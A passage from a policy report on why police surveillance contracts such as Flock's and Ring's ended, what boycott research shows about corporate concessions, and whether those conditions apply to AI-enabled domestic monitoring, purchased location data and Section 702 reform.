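### What makes an ending last

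In nearly every case where a deal ended, another supplier or agency could provide something similar. The main alternative to Flock was Axon, which had been its partner until early 2025 and then became a direct competitor. *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police* (Stanley and Yu 2026), a paper for the ACLU, calls their split a "nasty public breakup." A year after the split, Denver and Longmont, Colorado, replaced Flock with competitors. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, told investors that a "significant number" of agencies wanted to switch to its plate readers, though the company wouldn't say how many had. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said he couldn't understand Denver's choice, since residents there had objected to sharing data for immigration enforcement and Axon works with ICE.

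Tempe avoided this kind of displacement by announcing that it would not look for another company.

Clearview is the clearest test of whether legal limits matter, because its private and government customers bought access to the same database and saw the same bad press. Only the private customers lost access, and Illinois's biometric privacy law covers them but not government customers. Retailers' greater concern for their image may also explain part of the difference.

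Amazon's and Microsoft's voluntary pledges have outlived the legal bans in Virginia and New Orleans. The companies gave up little by keeping their pledges, while the bans became a political liability once murders rose. So how long a limit lasts, even a legal one, may also depend on how much companies or politicians lose by keeping it.

It also matters who can enforce a law. Several American cities let residents sue over violations of their surveillance ordinances, and three localities let courts exclude evidence that police obtained in breach of them, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). San Francisco residents can sue, yet the city imposed no consequences on its police for having other agencies run face searches for them in breach of its ban. People can't sue over a search they don't know about. Clearview's opponents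 knew about its database because the company advertised that it had collected billions of faces.

### What boycott research adds

Social scientists have tested some of these conditions on much larger samples. In the best-known work, *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, King (2008) examined which companies gave in to boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. He tested the theory that outsiders rarely force a company to change directly, but succeed by threatening something it values, usually through the press, when it is already weak. As the theory predicted, companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a great deal of media attention, and this effect was stronger if their reputation had already declined.

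King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, separated the damage boycotts do to a company's market value, measured by its stock price, from the damage they do to its image, measured by national news coverage. Formal organizations, street demonstrations and celebrity endorsements brought a boycott more coverage but did not directly move the stock price. The sample contained 133 boycotts of 177 companies, and about a quarter of the boycotts won a concession, according to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). Stock prices fell by an average of half a percent after a boycott was announced and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage. Companies with the best reputations received 4.4 times as much coverage as companies missing from *Fortune*'s ranking of admired firms.

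King's explanation of why boycotts work even when customers keep buying fits Ring well. Nobody has shown that Ring lost sales, but it belongs to one of the most famous companies in the world, it was in the national news for days, and the dispute over ICE had already damaged its image. The explanation also fits the failure of the backlash against Clearview. Coverage could do little to hurt Clearview's sales to ICE, because the agency was not choosing a supplier for its reputation.

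The research is less useful for judging how often pressure works. King counted only boycotts reported by at least one of five national newspapers, so the failures exclude campaigns that none of them covered. The success rate for all boycotts is therefore probably lower than a quarter. Media attention and concessions may also share a cause, since a serious scandal attracts reporters and gives managers their own reasons to act. King studied companies, whose managers can change a policy privately, whereas a city council has to vote in public and its members may care more about crime figures than about national coverage.

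King has since wondered whether boycotts are losing their force as more groups use them. He suggested that companies might do better to "wait it out" because the public can't pay attention to any one controversy for long, according to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research. Ring gave up its Flock link within days but waited out the backlash over its other features, keeping Search Party and expanding Familiar Faces after news coverage faded. Local campaigns can use formal reviews to return to an issue, which consumers can't. San Diego's annual review, for instance, put the cameras back on the agenda whether or not reporters were still interested.

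### Getting used to being watched

If people stop noticing surveillance, opponents may never get a campaign started. Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan (2024) argue in *Privacy Nicks* that the law helps this happen. Privacy rules often depend on what people consider normal, and people can get used to being observed. Each small intrusion, or "privacy nick," seems too minor for the law to address, so it goes unchallenged and makes the next one seem normal. Their examples include the cameras and biometric sensors now spreading on doorbells, glasses and watches.

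The argument is especially strong for plate readers, because the Fourth Amendment protects only expectations of privacy that society considers reasonable. If a city runs cameras for ten years and nobody objects, a judge may conclude that no driver there expects to go unrecorded. Opponents who wait for a serious abuse before objecting could therefore lose part of their legal case.

Even some opponents of plate readers in the National Policing Institute's survey wanted to keep existing programs. San Diego's council renewed dozens of other police tools on the night it ended its plate reader program.

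But opinion turned against Flock after its cameras had been on many streets for years, which suggests that people don't steadily come to accept surveillance. They can apparently get used to a camera and still object when they learn about the network behind it. Ring's Super Bowl advertisement probably caused such anger for the same reason. Its viewers had lived with doorbell cameras for years, and the advertisement showed a whole street of them searching together. That suggests normalization depends partly on people not seeing how the devices and databases connect, so a leak, an audit or a careless advertisement can undo it quickly. It also helps explain why the integrated police systems that worry Ferguson have attracted so little protest.

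### Why these comparisons prove so little

Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, and 16 cases cover at most a quarter of them. The cases also influenced one another. Tempe, Dallas, San Diego and Ring were all responding to the same national story about Flock, so they are closer to one large event than to four separate tests.

They are also the cases that became famous, which favors cancellations, because disputes become famous when people are angry and something dramatic follows. Nobody keeps a list of councils that renewed a plate reader contract after one resident complained. Langley told NPR in August 2026 that Flock would add seven customers for each one it lost by the end of the year. Outsiders can't check that forecast, but even a much lower ratio would mean that the typical Flock decision in 2026 was a purchase that attracted little attention. The towns that made those purchases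 also had visible cameras, a council that could say no and the same news from other places, so a fair test of the conditions would have to include them.

Events that affect every city at once can be mistaken for local conditions. Many of the bans on police face recognition followed George Floyd's murder in 2020, when crime was a less urgent issue. By the spring of 2022, New Orleans had 67% more homicide reports over two years than over the previous two, according to Insurance Journal, and its council was moving to undo its ban. The technology had not become more visible or less open to abuse in the meantime. A Flock contract was also probably about as easy to end in 2024 as in 2026, but between those years ICE expanded its operations in American cities and the public learned what some officers had been searching for. Such shocks determine whether many cities act at all, and local conditions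 may then determine which ones do.

Companies that deny yielding to pressure also distort the comparison. McDonnell and King found that boycotted companies often respond by advertising their good works, which dilutes the criticism without acknowledging the critics. Ring's cancellation notice followed this pattern by praising neighbors whose videos had helped police after a shooting. Council members have the opposite incentive, so relying on both groups' own explanations would understate the effect of protest on companies and overstate its effect on councils.

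## Whether those conditions hold for AI-enabled domestic monitoring

AI-enabled domestic monitoring is a government's use of AI to search, combine or interpret data about people inside its own country. It often needs no new cameras, because the software works on existing footage, phone records and posts. The conditions that helped Flock's opponents are fairly well met when local police use AI to search their cameras. They are much less well met when a federal agency buys data or runs a model on records it already has, because few outsiders see that happen.

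### What agencies already use and what people fear

In August 2025 Flock announced Flock Intelligence, which lets police find images and records using ordinary words. Privacy advocates called it "abominable," according to Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025). The company's FreeForm tool lets officers search camera footage by typing phrases such as "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat." Such software typically converts pictures and text into lists of numbers, which are similar when the text accurately describes the picture, and returns the pictures that most closely match what the officer typed. According to Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm*, users can also search cameras shared by other agencies and businesses and get alerts about possible matches.

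Officers already use Flock's FreeForm to look for people on foot. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found at least hundreds of such searches, including one for a "heavy-set male with a black and white hat." Some mentioned the person's race or signs of political affiliation, and some covered many hundreds of cameras. Flock stresses that FreeForm does not use face recognition. But an officer can still follow someone for an afternoon by clothing and build, which is why New Orleans banned both face recognition and tracking by physical characteristics in 2020.

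Face recognition can also be added to existing equipment through software. Ring extended Familiar Faces to many older doorbells, ICE officers got Mobile Fortify as a phone app, and Project NOLA ran watch-list software on about 200 of its cameras in New Orleans. People fear a national version, in which a vendor with 100,000 police cameras switches on face recognition for all of them. BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* reported that Flock denies its plate readers recognize faces. No evidence to the contrary has come to light.

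Agencies also buy records of where phones have been. In *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto examined Webloc, a PenLink product that draws on up to 500 million devices worldwide. Some apps pass a phone's location to data brokers, and the instant auctions that decide which ad a person sees send details about the phone to dozens or hundreds of bidders. Each record includes an advertising ID that identifies the device. A Webloc user can mark an area on a map, list the phones that were there, and see where each one usually is at night and during the workday, up to three years back. PenLink told Citizen Lab that its suppliers obtain phone users' consent and filter out sensitive places.

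Citizen Lab's list of American Webloc customers includes the military, ICE, the Texas Department of Public Safety, and police in Los Angeles and Dallas, although the federal record of ICE's PenLink order doesn't name Webloc. The Department of Homeland Security began another no-bid contract for real-time location data on April 1, 2026, worth $2.9 million at first and up to $8.3 million, according to ScheerPost's *DHS Is Buying Access to Real-Time Location Data* (2026). PenLink's companion product, Tangles, can try to identify faces in pictures and judge the sentiment of a person's posts, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE acquires cellphone location data and social media monitoring tools* (2026). Much of this is ordinary database work, and AI matters most when it combines the results with an agency's other data.

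Government agencies also use general-purpose models such as OpenAI's. The military uses them on classified networks, under the contract terms that Anthropic and OpenAI disputed. Local police use narrower products. In the Texas abortion case, an officer wrote a report on the Flock search with Axon's Draft One, which drafts reports from body camera audio, according to 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock*. No public record shows an agency using a general-purpose model to profile Americans from purchased data, the use Anthropic's chief executive warned about, but this is only weak reassurance because much of the work is classified.

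### Applying the eight conditions

The table applies the conditions from the comparison of past cases to each form of monitoring. A "yes" in the row on substitutes counts against opponents.

| Condition | Plain-language footage search | Face recognition added by software | Purchased location and social media data | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Partly: people see the cameras but not the searches | Partly: the camera looks the same afterward | No: the data come from phones and websites | No: the work happens on agency computers |
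| Abuse documented | Partly: some searches mentioned race or politics | Yes: New Orleans police used live alerts that the council had not allowed | Yes: Homeland Security compiled dossiers on protesters | No: no case is public |
| One decider | Yes: a council, sheriff or police chief | Yes: the vendor or the customer | Yes: the agency's head, though many agencies buy | Yes: the president cut off one supplier by order |
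| Vote, renewal or sales at stake | Yes: camera contracts end or need new money | Partly: an update may need no new contract | Partly: contracts expire, but residents get no vote | Partly: Congress passes a defense bill every year |
| Both parties opposed | Yes: to Flock's cameras as a whole | Partly: to the IRS plan, but not to ICE's app | Yes: bills have sponsors from both parties | Partly: Republicans accepted only a weaker limit |
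| Cheap to stop | Yes: police would keep the cameras and footage | Partly: until officers rely on it | No: immigration agencies use it to find people | No: staff use the same models for other work |
| Substitute ready | Yes: rival companies sell similar platforms | Yes: Clearview and state systems | Yes: other brokers sell similar data | Yes: at least eight companies have military agreements |
| Enforceable law | Partly: some cities have oversight ordinances | Partly: some cities ban it, and Illinois limits companies | No | No: only contract terms that outsiders can't check |

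Footage search looks most like the Flock cases that ended in cancellation, and it is easy to stop because a council could switch off FreeForm and leave the cameras running. Stopping it may become harder, though. A police operator in Elk Grove, quoted on Flock's site, said that a search for one car sometimes returned 6,000 hits and that FreeForm cut them to three. Once detectives have worked that way for a few years, a council that wants to remove the feature may face the same argument that kept the cameras in Dallas.

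General-purpose models meet these conditions least well, largely because they have many uses. An agency could promise to stop using a model to study Americans and keep it for translation and memos, but outsiders couldn't check whether it had kept that promise the way they can check whether a city has removed a camera.

### A list of people who went to two protests

No public evidence shows a federal agency asking an AI model connected to its data who attended two protests in the same city, but some agencies have come close. In 2020 Homeland Security used Tangles to compile dossiers on Black Lives Matter protesters in Portland, Oregon. A California police department searched license plate reader data over an "immigration protest," according to 404 Media's *California Cops Investigate ‘Immigration Protest’ With AI-Camera System*. Flock also showed police in a webinar how to watch the No Kings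 protests, according to the summary in beSpacific's *Flock Taught Cops How to Surveil No Kings Protesters* (2026).

When the agency licenses location records from protesters' phones, its contracting staff and the data broker know, and a reporter who reads procurement notices may too. The protesters don't know, although they could have refused location access to the apps on their phones. The agency's leaders could stop the purchase, Congress could refuse to fund it, and the broker could decline to sell. Phone makers can also reduce the supply, as Apple did when it restricted tracking by apps.

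An agency can often link a phone's location data to a name. A phone that spends every night at one address probably belongs to someone who lives there, and the agency can look up the address in records it already holds or buys. The agency's engineers and privacy officers would know about this step, and judges can stop it if someone sues in time. In June 2026, federal judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the Trump administration from adding Social Security and citizenship records to a federal database and opening it to bulk searches by states, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). The linking in that case had visible effects, because states had used the database to cancel the voter registrations of people it wrongly flagged as noncitizens.

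Webloc's documentation describes a search for phones that were in two or more areas within a set period, so an agency doesn't need a language model to find them. A model would let the analyst make the request in plain words, and it would also match the phones to names and online posts and write the list. The analyst and perhaps a supervisor would know about the request. The model's supplier might notice it if the supplier runs the service and monitors requests, and the model might refuse, depending on its training and the contract.

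The list would also contain many people who hadn't protested. Suppose 1,000 people attended both protests, another 2,000 live or work inside the two areas, and the data cover 30% of phones. The search would return 900 phones, 600 of them belonging to people who were only at home or at work, and would miss 700 of the protesters. The model could remove people who are there every day, but only after examining all 900 phones' movements. Although Citizen Lab notes that poor data hardly matter to an agency following one known phone, they matter a great deal to someone listed by mistake.

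If agents use the list to knock on doors, the people they visit will know about the visit but perhaps not the reason for it. A defendant might learn the source of the evidence in court, and a judge could then exclude it. If the agency only adds the names to a watch list, nobody outside may find out. The people with the most reason to object would therefore learn about the monitoring last, if at all, after the agency had bought the data and made the list.

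### Reasons to expect another revolt

Some of the anger at Ring and Flock was about AI. Ring's Super Bowl advertisement showed software searching a whole street of cameras, and Senator Hawley's office called Flock's cameras "AI-powered" when he opened his investigation. But officials who cancelled Flock contracts mostly cited privacy, trust and outsiders' access to the data, and AI search was not among their main reasons. Their objections apply even more strongly to software that pools data from many sources, so a campaign against it could recruit the same people in both parties.

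Search logs have also exposed misuse that people could not see from the street. A network audit showed that Florida's wildlife agency had run immigration searches, each across more than 5,000 Flock networks, according to 404 Media's *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE*. Plain-language searches can leave even better evidence because they record the description the officer typed, whereas an officer looking up a plate can simply enter "investigation" as the reason. Reporters could therefore tell that some FreeForm searches mentioned race.

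Federal programs can also attract attention before anyone proves abuse, as Total Information Awareness did in 2002. In March 2026, 72 members of Congress called for an investigation of ICE and other agencies for buying location data without warrants.

### Reasons to doubt it

Logs help only if outsiders can read them. *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (van Pelt, 2025), published on a site critical of Flock, reported that in December 2025 the company removed officers' names, plate numbers and search filters from the logs it gives police agencies. A federal agency can withhold its own logs as classified or as law enforcement records. It can also classify a contract, which removes the procurement notice that would have been the first public sign of the deal.

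A supplier that objects is easy to replace. It may also lose government work, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires military and intelligence agencies to end contracts with vendors that repeatedly limit lawful uses of their tools, according to Lau and colleagues. Some buyers already get several tools from one company. Stanley and Yu describe Axon, Flock and Motorola as competing to sell police a single platform for cameras, emergency calls and other data. Motorola's platform includes an "AI assist suite" meant to combine these sources. A city that wanted to drop only the AI might have to undo a much larger contract.

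AI also reduces the number of employees who might refuse or leak. If an agency wanted to spend an hour on the records of each of 100,000 people, it would need 50 analysts working for a year, and any one of them could go to a reporter or an inspector general. A single contractor, Edward Snowden, exposed the National Security Agency's surveillance programs in 2013. With a model, a handful of people could review the same records, which would lower the chance that one of them leaks.

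Critics may themselves be monitored. A Florida fusion center, an office where agencies share intelligence, circulated a bulletin in 2026 about social media accounts that oppose Flock, according to 404 Media's *The Government Is Monitoring Anti-Flock TikTok and Instagram Accounts*. Police had a reason to look because people had damaged a few dozen cameras, but the monitoring could still discourage people who had only posted.

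These doubts apply most strongly to campaigns over federal analysis. By contrast, a city council that learns about FreeForm can still vote on it, and Flock's opponents already know how to request the records.

### Disclosure, council votes and audits

Disclosure rules could make up for the lack of a visible camera by telling people about searches they can't see. The Government Surveillance Transparency Act would require the government to notify people after it obtains their emails, location records or browsing data by court order, according to Sen. Ron Wyden's office (2026). The bill has Republican and Democratic sponsors and doesn't appear to have reached a vote. It would notify no one in the protest example, however, because an agency that buys data has no court order. A rule that covered purchases would have to require public notice before the first search, and perhaps a count of the people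 whose records the agency holds.

Requiring council approval of software updates would give residents a say in new features. Some cities' surveillance oversight ordinances already require a vote on new technology, but whether an update counts depends on the wording and on who interprets it. San Diego police treated Flock's Nova platform as exempt. Urbana's 2026 ordinance covers new police technology and databases, but a department might argue that a tool for searching old footage is neither. A simpler safeguard would be a contract term that keeps every new feature off until the council approves it. Cities can demand this now, and the change in Congress will make little difference.

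Audits are common, but agencies mostly audit themselves. EFF found biased search terms in Flock's data that had run through thousands of departments' systems, and none of those departments appeared to have flagged them. In April 2026 Flock introduced a tool to help customers with audits, according to Police Magazine's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance, Its Latest Trust & Compliance Tool* (2026). The tool can't help much if the search logs leave out details. In Dunwoody, Georgia, accounts linked to Flock itself ran more than 1,000 searches of the police network in 2025, and the logs concealed who had used the one called "Flock Intelligence," according to Have I Been Flocked's *Who Is Flock Intelligence?*.

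An independent auditor would need the officer's name and the full text of the search. Survey respondents liked the idea of outside audits, but no federal law requires them for police cameras. The prospects for oversight of federal systems improve in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Their committee chairs will be able to hold hearings and subpoena records, which could expose a program even if no bill passes.

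### Warrants for purchased data

*Chatrie* leaves open whether agencies may buy location records, because Justice Kagan's opinion is about police who "demand the information," a phrase quoted in WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026). The logic of the case may reach further. According to an analysis at Lawfare, Justice Gorsuch suggested that the Court might be giving the third-party doctrine a "quiet burial." But a court would first have to hear a case about a purchase, and people rarely learn that an agency has bought their data.

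Congress could close the gap by passing a law. The Government Surveillance Reform Act would stop the federal government from buying Americans' data from brokers, according to *Lofgren, Davidson, Wyden, and Lee Introduce Bipartisan FISA Reform Bill* (2026), from Representative Zoe Lofgren's office. Two Democrats, Lofgren and Wyden, and two Republicans, Warren Davidson and Mike Lee, introduced the bill. In June 2026, Lauren Boebert, a Colorado Republican, offered an amendment to a defense bill that would bar the Pentagon from spending money on data about citizens. Neither proposal had become law by early December.

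The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026) argued that Congress can limit AI surveillance without restricting AI, by closing loopholes that predate it. This is the strongest practical case for the bill, because lawmakers would not have to define "AI" or "mass surveillance," and the rule would apply to whichever company supplied the model. But the rule would not affect data that agencies already hold or collect directly, which a model could still search.

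Some senators tried to restrict the use of AI directly. In March, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed barring the Defense Department from using AI for domestic mass surveillance, according to her office's summary of the *AI Guardrails Act* (2026). In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee, with Republican support, added AI rules to its version of the annual defense bill. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, found the rules less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Even a strong rule in that bill might not cover Homeland Security, which buys much of the location data.

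### Section 702 and the Congress that sits from January

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act gives reformers their best opportunity. Congress passed it in 2008 to let intelligence agencies require American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. The agencies also collect messages Americans exchange with those targets, and the FBI can search the collection for an American's communications without a warrant. The agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

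The law expired on June 12, 2026, after the Senate blocked an extension and the House rejected a shorter one. Collection continues because a special court approved a year of it on March 17, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders stay in effect until their own end dates. The lapse was only partly a victory for privacy campaigners. Lau and colleagues report that senators were close to a three-year renewal when President Trump named Bill Pulte, a housing official without intelligence experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats feared he would use the data against Trump's opponents.

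Supporters of Section 702 have a serious case. The government credits it with contributing to more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefings. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that the Fourth Amendment doesn't always require a warrant for a search designed to gather foreign intelligence. The FBI has also cut its searches for Americans' data, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. But the 2025 figure was about a third higher than in 2024, an increase the intelligence director's office called slight.

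AI could weaken a warrant rule written for older software. The Congressional Research Service describes one option that would require a warrant for searches using terms that identify an American. An analyst using an AI model might never enter such a term. He could ask the model to summarize what a foreign target's contacts had written about a protest, and get a summary with information about many Americans. To prevent that, the rule would have to cover what the software reads or reports as well as what the analyst types.

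Supporters want to renew Section 702 before January. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said the plan was to attach the renewal to the defense bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Jim Himes, who is in line to lead the House Intelligence Committee, told The Hill that a renewal next year would produce "a very different 702." More than 25 civil society groups oppose using the defense bill and want a warrant rule and an end to data purchases. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided.

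If the law isn't in the defense bill, the new Congress will have about ten weeks before the court's approval runs out on March 17, 2027. The deadline favors reformers because this power ends if Congress does nothing, unlike a Flock contract that renews automatically. In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026), Wyden said he had never felt so close to real reform. He would still need the votes of Democrats such as Himes who support the program.

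The agencies may also have a substitute. In June two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft an executive order that could authorize surveillance to fill the gap if necessary. Without such an order, the government would generally have to get a court order for each target. Trump could also veto a reform bill, and in June he demanded that any such legislation include his voter ID bill. In 2003 opponents of Total Information Awareness avoided a veto by putting their ban in a military spending bill that President Bush needed. Reformers could try that again, but the next fiscal year's spending bills aren't due until October, months after the March deadline.
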